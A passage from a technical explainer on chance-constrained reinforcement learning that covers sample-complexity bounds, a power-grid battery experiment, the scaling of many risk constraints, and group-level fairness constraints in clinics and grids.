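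|S||A| × [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ]

With this many, the returned policy satisfies every chance constraint, and its return is within ε of the best policy that passes the rounded test with a margin of ρ to spare. (An inexact planner adds its own error.)

The factor |S||A| is there because the learner has to sample every state-action pair. The first term in the brackets is the cost of estimating returns, and the second is the cost of telling safe policies from unsafe ones near the limit. The two terms respond differently to the settings:

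| Change | Return term | Safety term |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the permitted loss of return, ε | 4 times as large | unchanged |
| Halve the safety margin, ρ | unchanged | 4 times as large |
| Raise γ from 0.9 to 0.99 | 1,000 times as large | 10 times as large |

The margin ρ can't exceed the risk limit δ, so a strict limit makes the second term large. At δ = 0.001, 1/ρ² is at least a million.

Lu and Yi also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no algorithm can do substantially better on every problem. For the safety term, they construct a problem in which one action in each state is slightly less likely to lead to failure than the others, and the algorithm isn't told which. A safe policy has to choose that action nearly always in nearly every state. Each sample gives very little information about which action it is, because the failure probabilities differ by an amount proportional to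 (1 − γ)ρ.

The return term is the same as in an ordinary MDP or in a CMDP that allows small violations. This supports the paper's main claim, that chance constraints can make computation harder without requiring more data. But the construction for the safety term uses policies with violation probabilities of about 0.22 or more, so the lower bound does not show that a risk limit of 0.001 requires a constant times a million samples. The occurrence of a rare event also varies less from sample to sample, so strict limits may need fewer samples than the formula suggests.

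The formula also predicts actual sample sizes poorly. With the power-grid test's cut-off time and its margin of 0.0035, the condition in the proof requires roughly 10 billion samples per state-action pair. In the experiment, 1,500 per pair were nearly always enough to return a policy. The proof has to cover the worst case for every policy at once, and the certificates in the experiment were far tighter than this worst-case bound.

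### The earlier bound

*On the Optimal Deterministic Policy Learning in Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Yi, Lu and Wu, 2026), a poster on work first published in 2025, presents an algorithm that estimates the transition probabilities and simulates every deterministic policy in the estimated model. It discards the policies that appear to violate a constraint and returns the remaining policy with the highest reward.

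Yi and colleagues divide the error in each estimated safe probability into three parts. Model error falls as 1/√N with N samples per state-action pair, simulation error falls as 1/√M with M simulated trajectories, and the error from stopping each simulation early falls exponentially with its length. Apart from a logarithmic factor, their bound on the total number of samples is

(f_max)² |S|²|A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ Δ_min²)

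Δ_min is the smallest difference between any policy's probability of being safe and the required probability. If even one bad policy exactly meets the required probability, Δ_min is zero and the bound is infinite. Lu and Yi require only that one good policy has a margin from the required probability, and rejecting a borderline policy does no harm.

The other new quantity, f_max, is the highest probability density of the total cost. When many trajectories have nearly the same cost, a small error in the model can push a large share of them over the budget. Lu and Yi's rounding removes f_max from the bound, but a policy whose cost often falls just below the budget may satisfy the chance constraint and still fail the rounded test, however many samples the learner has.

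Lu and Yi restate the earlier result in their own terms as |S|²|A|(1 − γ)⁻⁴(ε⁻² + ρ⁻²). For 176 states and γ = 0.85, the new return term is about 1,200 times smaller and the new safety term about 52,000 times smaller. These ratios omit constants and logarithmic factors, and the two results rest on different assumptions, so the ratios are not estimates of the improvement on a real problem.

### What the guarantee assumes

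The improved bound requires a known, fixed limit d₀ on the number of possible next states. This suits a battery controller when the battery's charge changes predictably and the only random input is demand, which has four possible values. Because the confidence sets grow with d₀, the bound is a poor fit for a robot that wind can push to any of thousands of nearby positions.

The learner also needs a generative model, which *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) describes as an oracle that returns a sample of the next state for any state-action pair. This removes the problem of exploration, since the learner can sample from a state without first reaching it. In practice the generative model is usually a simulator, because operators cannot overload a real power grid 1,500 times to collect samples. The certificate then applies only to the simulator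 and does not cover differences between it and the real grid.

The guarantee compares the returned policy only with policies that pass the rounded test with a margin of ρ. Lu and Yi show that a policy qualifies if its true violation probability is at most δ − 2ρ and the probability that its cost falls in the range affected by rounding is at most ρ. In the power-grid test, the second condition allows at most 0.35% of a policy's trajectories to cost between 0.223 and 0.30.

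The comparison also includes only deterministic policies, whereas *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) notes that such constraints generally require randomised ones. On a small synthetic problem from Lu and Yi, the best deterministic policy that does not depend on the budget or the time had a return of 4.404. A numerical search over randomised policies found one with a return of 4.510, about 2% higher.

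The remaining assumption is that a planner can find the best certified policy. Lu and Yi's sample bound counts only draws from the generative model, not the computation needed for planning. The same draws are reused for every remaining budget and time step, but the planner still has to fill in a table with an entry for each combination of state, budget and time step. In the power-grid test, the table for one policy has up to 1.67 million entries (176 states, 198 budget values and 48 time steps), and each entry requires its own search for the worst distribution. Finding the best of all policies that react to the budget is NP-hard even without any uncertainty, so more data would not make it easier.

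### Learning without a model, then validating

Lu and Yi's model-free algorithm uses randomised policies that can depend on the remaining budget and the time. It follows sampled gradients of the return and the violation probabilities, with a quadratic penalty when those probabilities exceed a tightened limit of δ − 2ρ.

To reduce noise, the algorithm estimates the gradient from a large batch of trajectories at regular intervals. In between, it uses smaller batches to estimate only how much the gradient has changed since the last update. This change is small when the policy has barely moved, so estimating it takes fewer trajectories.

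The optimisation guarantee is only that the resulting policy is, on average, close to a stationary point, which may be far from the best policy. At a stationary point, the constraints hold and, to first order, no small change in the parameters would improve the return without breaking them. Halving the distance from stationarity takes about eight times as many samples. The proof also requires several technical conditions, including an initial policy that already meets the tightened limit.

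Safety does not depend on any of these optimisation conditions, because the algorithm applies the data-splitting remedy to the violation probability. After training, it picks one of the policies from training at random and runs it on fresh trajectories. It accepts the policy if the observed violation rate plus ρ/2 is at most δ for every constraint, and otherwise returns "unresolved".

Lu and Yi tried both algorithms on the synthetic problem with a risk limit of 0.13. In this problem, an agent passes through eight states and chooses a safe or a risky action in each. Visiting a bad state breaks the constraint only during the first 14 time steps, because discounting brings the cost of a later visit below the budget.

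The model-free algorithm made 250,000 updates using 168 million trajectories. The last policy had a return of 4.362 and a violation probability of 0.1277. This was above the tightened limit of 0.123, as expected with a fixed penalty, but the excess was smaller than the margin. The algorithm randomly selected the policy from update 59,611, which had a lower return of 4.295. Its violation rate on 602,267 fresh trajectories was 0.1262. Adding ρ/2 gave 0.1279, so the algorithm accepted the policy.

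The model-based algorithm needed much less data to produce a certified policy. In all 150 trials, 80,000 sampled transitions were enough, or 5,000 for each unknown row. With 8 million transitions per row, its average return was 4.400, within 0.1% of the best deterministic policy in the comparison. A baseline that limited the average cost also produced safe policies, but reached only 3.908.

### The power-grid test

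Lu and Yi's main experiment tests only the model-based algorithm. The simulator is based on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard small model of a power grid, with a battery at one of the 14 connection points. The controller observes the battery's charge, the time of day and the level of demand, then charges the battery, discharges it or waits. The reward is the operating benefit, and the cost measures how severely the most heavily loaded line is overloaded. The total discounted cost may exceed 0.30 with probability at most 0.15.

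The planner chose from 145 policies fixed in advance: 144 simple threshold rules and one that never used the battery. The baseline could also randomise between these policies at the start of a run. It imposed Markov's surrogate, an average cost of at most 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, with the same confidence sets. Lu and Yi generated 60 independent datasets at each sample size:

| Samples per state-action pair | Chance-constrained algorithm | Expected-cost baseline |
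|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | no policy | no policy |
| 1,500 | policy in 59 of 60 trials, return 4.452 | no policy |
| 3,750 | policy in all 60, the best one in 8 | no policy |
| 4,000 | policy in all 60, the best one in 52 | no policy |
| 5,000 | the best policy in all 60, return 4.464 | no policy |
| 10,000 | policy in all 60 | no policy |
| 20,000 | policy in all 60 | policy in all 60, average return 4.453 |

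With a million samples per pair, the baseline's average return was only 4.455. Even with the transition probabilities known exactly, its best possible return under the surrogate is 4.45525, so more data could not have closed the gap. The experiment therefore separates the conservatism caused by uncertainty about the transitions, which shrinks with more samples, from the conservatism caused by the surrogate, which remains.

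That loss is only about 0.2% of the return here. The clearer advantage is in sample size, but the baseline uses Markov's inequality, the crudest of the standard bounds on total cost. Lu and Yi did not test a CVaR or Cantelli surrogate, which might have needed less data or achieved a higher return.

All 599 policies that the chance-constrained algorithm returned were safe under the true transition probabilities. This is weaker evidence than 599 different policies would be, because the algorithm mostly returned the same two. It chose one of them in every successful trial with up to 3,500 samples, and the other in all 60 trials with 5,000. The test also used a single small benchmark with one constraint and few enough candidates for the planner to check every one.

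## How the difficulty grows with the number of constraints

Lu and Yi define the CCMDP with any number m of chance constraints, but both of their test problems have only one. Other experiments in this field used small numbers too:

| Experiment | What the policy had to keep within limits | Risk limits |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and Yi, power grid and synthetic problem | one total cost | 1 |
| Peng and colleagues, car and wheeled robot | distance to one other vehicle | 1 |
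| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, pigment reactor | nitrate and pigment ratio | 1, shared |
| Sun and colleagues, power plant | two temperatures | 1, shared |
| Mowbray and colleagues, lutein reactor | three process limits | 1, shared |
| Giuseppi and Pietrabissa, cart-pole | pole angle and cart position | 2, on the share of time outside the range |
| Paternain and colleagues, navigation | distance to five obstacles | 5 |

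None of these experiments shows how a method behaves with a hundred constraints, so most of what follows rests on theory and illustrative calculations.

A single risk limit shared by all the conditions is much stricter than a separate limit of the same size for each, but it can be easier to compute with. Under a shared limit of 0.05, at most 5% of runs may break even one condition. If 1,000 conditions each have their own limit of 0.05, a policy may break up to 50 of them per run on average.

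Adding constraints affects how the designer divides the permitted risk, how long planning takes, how many trajectories a test needs and how well training works. These effects grow at very different rates, and under some conditions two of them hardly grow.

### Dividing one risk limit

Suppose a power grid has 100 lines, and the probability that at least one line overloads during a run must be at most 0.05. Many methods need a separate constraint for each line. By Boole's inequality, limiting each line's overload probability to 0.0005 is enough to meet the overall limit.

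Dividing a joint violation limit of 0.05 equally among 100 power lines gives each line a limit of 0.0005. How much reward this wastes depends on whether the lines overload together. If they overload independently and each uses its full limit, the joint violation probability is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or 0.0488, almost the full 0.05. If they always overload together, for example in a storm, the joint violation probability is only 0.0005, so the separate limits are 100 times stricter than necessary. If the lines fall into ten independent regions, and all the lines in a region overload together, the limits are about ten times too strict.

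Dividing the limit does further damage when the method then applies another conservative bound to each part. The last two columns of this table show how many standard deviations a condition's average must lie from its limit:

| Conditions | Risk limit for each | Cantelli's inequality | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 4.4 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 14.1 | 2.58 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 44.7 | 3.29 |
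| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 141.4 | 3.89 |

If the designer knows that the outcomes are normally distributed, going from 1 condition to 1,000 only roughly doubles the required distance from the limit. Under Cantelli's inequality, the distance grows with the square root of the number of conditions. It reaches 141 standard deviations at 1,000 conditions, and few real processes could operate that far from a limit. Mowbray and colleagues, who combine the two inequalities, therefore scale down the resulting back-offs.

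### Risk allocation

An equal split is often a poor one, because some conditions are much harder to satisfy than others. Risk allocation divides the limit unequally. A common procedure starts from equal shares and repeats three steps:

1. Find the best policy under the current shares.
2. Measure how much of its share each condition uses.
3. Take the unused risk from the conditions with room to spare and give it to those at their limit.

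The previous policy still satisfies the new limits, so the best achievable return cannot fall from one round to the next.

On the grid with 100 lines, suppose only five lines are ever heavily loaded and each of the others overloads with probability 0.00001. Those 95 lines use less than 0.001 of the total allowed probability of 0.05. Dividing the remaining 0.049 among the other five gives each a limit of about 0.0098, or 20 times its equal share. Under Cantelli's inequality, the required distance for these five lines falls from 44.7 standard deviations to about 10.

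Risk allocation works well when few constraints matter. It doesn't account for failures that coincide, because it still adds up the individual probabilities. If all 100 lines are heavily loaded and fail in the same storms, each line is allowed a failure probability of 0.0005, and reallocating the risk doesn't help.

The procedure also takes a lot of computation and data in reinforcement learning. Every round requires training a new policy, and the shares are hard to measure. Estimating a violation probability of 0.0005 to within 10%, at 95% confidence, takes about 768,000 trajectories. With fewer trajectories, the learner may take risk away from a condition that needs it.

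### The scenario approach

The scenario approach avoids dividing the risk. It draws N random scenarios, such as N possible days of demand and weather, and looks for the best decision that satisfies every condition in all of them. A scenario counts as violated if any condition fails in it, so the method works directly with the joint violation probability.

Campi and Garatti proved in 2008 how many scenarios this takes when the problem is convex. Let n be the number of quantities that the designer chooses. The probability that the solution's true violation probability exceeds δ is at most

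Σᵢ (N choose i) δⁱ (1 − δ)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to n − 1

The number of conditions doesn't appear in this formula. In a convex problem, at most n of the sampled scenarios determine the solution, and removing any of the others would not change it. The other scenarios therefore act like test data on which the solution satisfies the conditions.

Suppose an operator fixes a schedule of ten power levels in advance. With δ = 0.05 and 95% confidence, 311 scenarios are enough, whether the grid has 10 lines or 1,000. The optimisation does get larger, since with 1,000 lines the schedule has to satisfy 311,000 ordinary constraints.

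The result is somewhat conservative. Even in the worst case that the theorem covers, a schedule based on 311 scenarios has an average violation probability of about 3.2%, so its violation probability is usually below the allowed 5%. The designer can recover some reward by discarding a few of the scenarios that reduce it most and using a correspondingly weaker bound. A newer version of the theory bases the bound on the number of scenarios that determined the solution, which gives a better bound when that number is far smaller than n.

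The policy is the main obstacle to using the scenario approach in reinforcement learning. A neural network can react to events, unlike a schedule of ten numbers, but training one is not a convex problem, so the theorem does not apply. Even if it did, a small network with 10,000 parameters would need about 203,000 scenarios. The number of scenarios needed depends on the complexity of the decision instead of the number of constraints, which is an advantage only when the decision is simple.

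Limiting the probability of any violation suits constraints that share one risk limit better than constraints with separate limits. If each of 1,000 lines may violate its constraint with probability up to 0.05, a schedule that keeps the probability of any violation across all the lines to 0.05 meets every line's limit, but it may be much more cautious than the designer asked for.

### Budget tables multiply

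The difficulty grows fastest for exact planning with limits on total cost. The planner must track a remaining budget for every constraint, and Lu and Yi note that its running time may be proportional to the number of combinations of these budgets. Ten constraints with 20 budget levels each give 20¹⁰ combinations, or about 10¹³.

In their power-grid test, the budget had 198 values. If every added constraint had a budget as finely divided as the first, the table for one policy would grow as follows:

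| Constraints | Table entries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 million |
| 2 | 331 million |
| 3 | 66 billion |

Each constraint also needs its own violation probabilities for all of these entries, because the policy's actions may depend on every budget, and an action chosen to preserve one budget can use up another.

Adding limits on average cost to a CMDP does not add states. Its linear program uses visit frequencies as its variables, so 1,000 such limits add 1,000 rows.

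For chance constraints, the table stays small in some important cases. When all the conditions share one limit on the probability of any violation, the state needs only one extra flag, which records whether a violation has occurred, however many conditions there are. With 100 power lines, this flag doubles the number of states. Setting a separate limit for each line would require 100 flags, which have about 10³⁰ possible combinations.

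The designer can also restrict the search to policies that ignore the remaining budgets. The violation probability of each constraint then depends only on its own budget, so the planner can use a separate table for each constraint. Ten constraints with 20 levels each need 200 budget entries per state and time step instead of 10¹³. The restriction can reduce the reward, as it did for the overheating machine in the section on planning.

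A neural network can avoid the table by taking the budgets as inputs, so ten budgets add only ten inputs. Lu and Yi's model-free algorithm takes a similar approach. However, this gives up exact planning, so the learned policy is no longer guaranteed to be the best one.

More constraints also complicate randomised policies. An optimal mixture needs at most two policies when there is one chance constraint but may need m + 1 when there are m, so a designer with 100 constraints might have to find and store 101 policies.

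### Sampling grows slowly when constraints share data

In the validation test that ends Lu and Yi's model-free algorithm, the number of fresh trajectories per constraint, for a margin ρ and m constraints, is

M = 2 log(2m/ζ) / ρ²

where ζ is the permitted probability that any of the estimates is off by more than ρ/2. To keep this total at ζ, the rule gives each constraint a share of ζ/m. The chance of a large error falls exponentially with the number of trajectories, so dividing ζ by 1,000 costs relatively little. With ρ = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the rule gives:

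| Constraints | Trajectories per constraint | Total without sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74,000 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 120,000 | 1.2 million |
| 100 | 166,000 | 17 million |
| 1,000 | 212,000 | 212 million |

The last column gives the theorem's count, which uses a separate batch of trajectories for each constraint. But the argument requires only that the trajectories are independent of each other, however closely related the constraints are. If every trajectory shows the cost for every constraint, as on a power grid where the simulator reports all the line loads, one batch of 212,000 trajectories can test all 1,000 constraints. Lu and Yi already use each trajectory for all the constraints during training.

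Sharing fails when a trajectory is informative about only some of the constraints. A run in calm weather provides no data on failures during storms, and treating one patient provides no direct evidence about limits that protect other kinds of patient. In the extreme case, each trajectory counts towards only one constraint, and the designer needs the full 212 million trajectories.

Assuming a suitable planner, the model-based algorithm's bound on the total number of samples does not contain m, the number of constraints, because the algorithm uses the same confidence sets to certify every constraint. More constraints can still make the guarantee less useful, since each new one may rule out some of the best policies that the guarantee compares against.

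*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) studies the corresponding question for limits on average cost. Like Lu and Yi's model-based method, its algorithm uses samples from a generative model to estimate a model with finitely many states and actions. The paper analyses learning both when small violations are acceptable and when the policy must satisfy every constraint exactly. It shows that several constraints need their own analysis even for averages, but it does not cover limits on the probability of a high total cost.

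For a shared limit, testing the joint event directly is much cheaper than testing each condition. Petsagkourakis and colleagues reduce every trajectory to one number,

C = the largest value of gⱼ(sₜ) over all constraints j and time steps t

where gⱼ is positive when constraint j is violated. The run is safe exactly when C ≤ 0, so the learner only has to estimate one probability. If at most two of their 1,000 simulated runs are unsafe, the test certifies 99% safety at 99% confidence. That would be equally true with 2,000 constraints.

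Testing a joint limit of 0.05 on 100 conditions directly takes far fewer runs than dividing the limit among them. At 95% confidence, 59 runs without any failure are enough to certify the joint limit. Certifying a limit of 0.0005 for each condition, with the 5% permitted error also divided by 100, takes about 15,200 runs without a failure. But the direct test gives only a single number, which does not show which condition needs attention.

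Even with enough trajectories for a valid test, a good policy may fail, because it must pass for every constraint. Suppose that its true violation probabilities for ten constraints lie exactly at the acceptance threshold, so that it passes each test about half the time. If the ten estimates are independent, it passes all ten tests about once in a thousand attempts. The designer therefore has to leave more margin when more constraints are close to their limits.

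### Training with many multipliers

With m constraints, the Lagrangian update becomes

θ ← θ + α(∇J + λ₁∇p₁ + … + λₘ∇pₘ)

where pᵢ is the probability of satisfying constraint i and λᵢ is its multiplier. The arithmetic is easy, because a trajectory's sum of scores is the same for every constraint. The learner can add up the weights of all the broken constraints and multiply that sum once.

Noise is a bigger problem. Suppose a policy breaks each of 1,000 constraints with probability 0.04, below the limit of 0.05, and the learner estimates these probabilities from the same 1,000 trajectories. On average, about 50 constraints will appear violated, and their multipliers will rise. These multipliers fall again after later batches, but they cannot go below zero, so the errors do not cancel completely. The learner may end up with hundreds of small, unnecessary multipliers that together make the policy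 too cautious.

Strict limits have the opposite problem, because a policy with a violation probability of 0.0005 breaks the constraint only about twice in a batch of 4,096 trajectories. Even though the constraints share trajectories, Lu and Yi's upper bound on the training data their algorithm needs grows at least in proportion to the number of constraints, m, because the bound on the total noise in the constraint gradients grows with m. Training may need less data than this upper bound in practice.

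The multipliers also depend on each other. Raising one changes the policy, which changes the violation probabilities of the other constraints and therefore the multipliers they need. Even a single multiplier can oscillate around the solution indefinitely, as the section on Lagrangian methods showed. A version of SPIL for 1,000 constraints would have 1,000 integrals acting on the same policy, and the tests on cars and robots do not show whether settings tuned for one constraint would still prevent oscillation.

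Petsagkourakis and colleagues object to adaptive multipliers because they consider the usual updates hard to justify in theory for inequality constraints. They also warn of numerical problems when there are many constraints and different ones are active at different times. A multiplier that has fallen to zero while its constraint was satisfied has to grow again when the constraint becomes active, and the policy may violate the constraint in the meantime.

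The theoretical part of this objection is weaker than it was in 2020. Lu, Lin and colleagues have since proved that the final policy converges with several multipliers, though for limits on averages and with modified updates. The practical part remains plausible, but Petsagkourakis and colleagues did not test it, because they did not compare their method with adaptive multipliers.

### One penalty for all the constraints

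Their alternative uses a single fixed weight κ and maximises

J − κ Σₜ Σⱼ (max(gⱼ(sₜ) + bⱼ,ₜ, 0))ᵖ

where bⱼ,ₜ is the back-off for constraint j at time t. The inner sum is a p-norm raised to the power p. With p = 1 the penalty is the total amount by which the policy exceeds the tightened limits, and with p = 2 it is the sum of the squares. They used p = 1 when the equations of the process were known and p = 2 when the learner had only data.

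The choice of p matters near the limit. In the earlier example, where the return fell by 10 for each unit of x and the constraint required x ≥ 0.9, a quadratic penalty always left x below 0.9. A penalty of κ(0.9 − x) has the same slope however small the violation, so any κ above 10 gives exactly x = 0.9. With many constraints, κ has to be large enough for the most demanding one, and the designer must put all of them on a comparable scale. Petsagkourakis and colleagues did this by expressing each quantity as a fraction of its limit.

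The paper calls its values of κ arbitrary, which is reasonable because safety does not depend on κ. If the penalty is too weak, the final test fails and the search increases the back-offs. The search therefore adjusts one back-off factor for each constraint instead of adjusting multipliers.

Mowbray and colleagues present this as a way to scale to larger problems, since it needs only one factor per constraint. This is better than tuning a back-off for every constraint at every time step. But testing every combination of just three values per factor would take 27 training runs with three constraints and 59,049 with ten. Bayesian optimisation tests far fewer combinations, but it still has to estimate how the factors interact.

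A further difficulty is that the search criterion of Petsagkourakis and colleagues measures only the squared difference between the certified safe probability and the required one. With one constraint, there may be only one factor that makes this difference zero. With two, a large factor for one constraint can compensate for a small factor for the other, so there is typically a curve of solutions, and with 100 there are vastly more. These solutions divide the risk differently and can earn very different rewards, but they all score the same on the criterion.

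### One network for each constraint

The lexicographic method of Giuseppi and Pietrabissa needs C + 1 networks for C constraints. At about 400 runs per network, as in the cart-pole test, 100 constraints would require about 40,000 runs. The number of runs grows only linearly, and a designer could train the networks in parallel.

Combining constraints is difficult because the controller considers the main objective only when some action passes every constraint's check. The cart-pole controller had five actions to choose from. With limits of 5%, at least one action passed both checks in only 11% of steps, rising to 27% with limits of 15%. Each further constraint can only reduce the share of steps in which the main objective can affect the choice of action.

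The order of the constraints also matters more as their number grows. Suppose some actions satisfy the first two of 100 constraints, but none of them also satisfies the third. Among these actions, the controller chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost for the third constraint and ignores the other 97, even if an action slightly worse for the third would have satisfied them all. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa acknowledge that the result generally depends on the order when no policy can satisfy every constraint. This dependence is acceptable if the constraints have a natural ranking, such as avoiding a collision before saving fuel, but not if they are equally important.

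### Constraints that cannot all hold

Each new constraint can only shrink the set of acceptable policies, and constraints that are easy to meet separately may be impossible to meet together. The sum of a policy's violation probabilities is the average number of constraints it breaks per run, and for an acceptable policy this sum can be no larger than the sum of the risk limits. If every possible policy breaks an average of at least six of 100 constraints per run, no policy can meet a risk limit of 0.05 on every constraint, because those limits add up to only five.

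For an example with two constraints, let x be a number between 0 and 1 that describes how a battery divides its support between two districts. The first district has an overload with probability 0.2(1 − x) and the second with probability 0.2x. The two probabilities always add up to 0.2:

| Risk limit for each district | Acceptable values of x |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 only |
| 0.05 | none |

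A limit of 0.05, or even zero, could be met for either district alone. With a limit of 0.05 for both, both constraints are violated at x = 0.5, so a Lagrangian learner there raises both multipliers. One pushes x up and the other pushes it down by the same amount, so the policy does not change and the multipliers keep growing. If the learner divides each step by one plus the sum of the multipliers, as SPIL does with its single multiplier, the reward's influence on the policy gradually shrinks to zero.

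With two constraints, a designer could spot a conflict from the multipliers. With 1,000, growing multipliers may mean that a few constraints conflict, that training has not finished or that some estimates are noisy. An "unresolved" result from Lu and Yi's algorithms is also ambiguous, because it may mean that no suitable policy exists or that the data are insufficient to certify one. Their model-free guarantee also requires a feasible initial policy, and with 1,000 constraints, finding one may take most of the effort.

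## Chance constraints for many groups

When each constraint protects a different group, only some of the difficulties of having many constraints arise together, and which ones arise depends on which groups a trajectory affects. In a clinic, each trajectory is the treatment of one patient, who belongs to one group, whereas every decision on a power grid affects all the districts.

### The clinic and the grid

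One patient's treatment cannot use up another's budget, so the clinic's policy has to track only one remaining budget at a time. On the grid, the best action may depend on how much budget every district has left. The clinic needs more data, however, because its constraints cannot all share the same trajectories, as the grid's can. The table assumes that each budget has 198 possible values, as in Lu and Yi's power-grid test, and uses their validation rule from the previous section with a margin of 0.01.

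| | Clinic | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Budget combinations, 10 groups | 1,980 | about 9 × 10²² |
| Trajectories to test 1,000 constraints | 212 million | 212,000 |

A shared policy links the groups in both settings. In the earlier battery example, the overload probabilities of the two districts always added up to 0.2, however the battery divided its support. More information about the districts would not remove this conflict. Suppose instead that x is the dose of a drug and two groups of patients respond to it in opposite ways, with the same numbers. If the policy takes each patient's group as an input, it can give each group its best dose, and both violation probabilities fall to zero. Otherwise it has to give everyone the same dose, and the conflict returns.

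If the policy can treat the groups independently, the clinic's problem splits into separate problems with one constraint each, and the methods for a single constraint apply. Incomplete records, or rules against using a patient's group, can prevent this. Full independence is also hard to achieve with a neural network, because an update that helps one group changes parameters that the policy uses for the others.

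### What a pooled limit permits

As the first section showed, a single limit for the whole population can fail to protect a small group. For example, if the violation probability is 4% for 99% of patients and 60% for the remaining 1%, the overall probability is 4.56%, which satisfies a limit of 5%.

Maximising reward may produce this pattern. Suppose preventing a violation reduces reward by 10 units in the small group and by 1 unit in the rest of the population. Reward is then highest when the permitted 5% of violations includes the entire small group and 4.04% of everyone else.

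### Small groups and missing signals

Group-level constraints prevent this, but each group then needs its own data. Estimating a violation probability of 5% to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 trajectories from the group. If patients arrive at random from the whole population, the total depends on the group's share:

| Group's share of the population | Trajectories needed in all |
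|---|---|
| 10% | about 18,000 |
| 1% | about 180,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1.8 million |

A simulator can often generate patients from a chosen group, which brings the number of trajectories needed for that group back to 1,800, but a hospital cannot choose who falls ill. With 1,000 groups, some of the estimates are also very likely to be off by more than a percentage point. Being 95% confident that all of them are within one percentage point takes about 7,800 trajectories per group.

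During training, the learner also updates its multipliers after each batch, which contains too few trajectories to estimate most groups' violation rates. With 1,000 equally large groups and batches of 256 trajectories, a group is absent from a batch with probability 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 0.77, so roughly three quarters of the multipliers get no signal. Most of the groups that do appear have only one trajectory, so their observed violation rate is either 0 or 1. A group whose true violation probability is 5% produces a violation about once every 78 batches, and the learner changes the policy after every batch.

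The learner has to leave the multiplier of an absent group unchanged. If a program instead recorded a violation rate of zero for absent groups, the multiplier of a group with a violation probability of 20%, four times the limit, would rise by 0.15 on average when the group is present and fall by 0.05 when it is absent. Because the group is absent so often, its multiplier would fall slightly over time.

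Averaging over more batches reduces the noise, but collecting 1,800 trajectories per group takes about 7,000 batches, most of them generated by outdated policies. The learner could also combine data from similar groups, but this assumes that their violation probabilities are similar, which is what the constraints are meant to check.

### Overlapping groups

People usually belong to several groups at once. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups because, for each attribute, a group's definition can require a yes, require a no or ignore it.

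Chance constraints can hold for every group defined by a single attribute and still fail for groups defined by a combination of attributes. Suppose that two attributes divide the population into four equal parts, and that the violation probability is 0.10 for people with both attributes or neither and 0 for people with exactly one. Every group defined by a single attribute then has a violation probability of 0.05, but half of the population faces twice that risk.

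Each person belongs to 1,024 of the 59,049 groups, so one trajectory provides evidence about 1,024 constraints. If every group has the same risk limit, the designer needs only the 1,024 constraints for groups that specify all ten attributes, because the violation probability of any broader group is an average over the fully specified groups it contains. But these are the smallest groups, each with about 0.1% of the population if the attributes are independent and evenly split.

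### A game between a learner and a regulator

Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, developed a method that does not need a separate multiplier update for every group. In their setting each state has features, such as the demographics of a neighbourhood, and a function g(s) is 1 if the state belongs to a given group and 0 otherwise. A reward counts towards every group that contains the current state, so a single trajectory can serve many groups, as on the grid. The expected reward of group g is

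V^g(π) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) g(sₜ) ]

The goal is to maximise total reward while giving every group at least α.

Eaton and colleagues turn this into a repeated game between two algorithms, a regulator and a learner. The regulator looks for the group that falls furthest short and puts a weight C on it. The learner then solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which rewards for that group count 1 + C times. With C = 25, the value in their experiment, a reward of 0.1 for the chosen group counts as 2.6. The regulator may choose a different group in the next round. The final result is a mixture that picks one of the learner's policies at random.

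The theory assumes that each player has an oracle, a subroutine that solves its part of the problem. The learner's oracle finds the best policy for a given reward. The regulator's oracle receives one number for each state and finds the group with the lowest total. Searching all 59,049 groups is easy, but thirty attributes would define about 2 × 10¹⁴ groups, so the oracle would need a faster method than checking each one. Eaton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on efficient oracles.

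For problems with a small number of states, the regulator adds random noise to the totals before choosing a group. Over many rounds, its choices are then nearly as effective as the best single group chosen in hindsight. The stated number of rounds is the larger of

32C²|S|⁶/γ² and (2C²/γ²) log(2|G|/ζ)

where |S| is the number of states, |G| is the number of groups, γ is the permitted average error and ζ is the permitted probability of failure. With C = 25, γ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.05, going from 3 groups to 59,049 raises the second expression from about 0.6 million to 1.8 million. The first is 2 trillion with only ten states. So the number of groups matters little in this bound, but the bound is far too large to predict actual training times.

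A second algorithm handles large state spaces by replacing the dependence on |S| with the size of a separator set. This is a collection of states on which any two groups differ at least once. For the 2ᵈ intersections of d groups, d states are enough. (The 59,049 groups above need at least 16, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 1,024 groups.)

In their experiments, Eaton and colleagues used a simpler algorithm, FairFictRL, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past choices. It converges in the limit, but can be exponentially slow in the worst case. The agent moved around a small graph whose nodes formed three groups, with rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per step. Without constraints, the best policy goes to a node worth 0.3 and stays there. Eaton and colleagues required an average reward of at least 0.04 per step for each group, and the mixture reached this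 after a few rounds.

Ignoring travel time, meeting the requirement requires spending 40% of steps in the lowest-reward group and 20% in the middle one, which reduces the total reward from 0.3 to 0.2 per step. The test shows that the game can work in practice, but it used three groups that did not overlap, so it provides no evidence about thousands of overlapping ones.

### Violations that a mixture hides

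The guarantee applies to the mixture as a whole. For example, suppose three policies each spend the whole run in a different group of the graph. Using them on 40%, 20% and 40% of runs gives every group its required average, even though each policy never visits two of the groups. This is a serious problem if an operator draws one policy and keeps it. In the battery example, supporting only one district, chosen by a coin toss, gives each district an overload probability of 0.10. If the operator tosses the coin only once, one district stays at 0.20 permanently.

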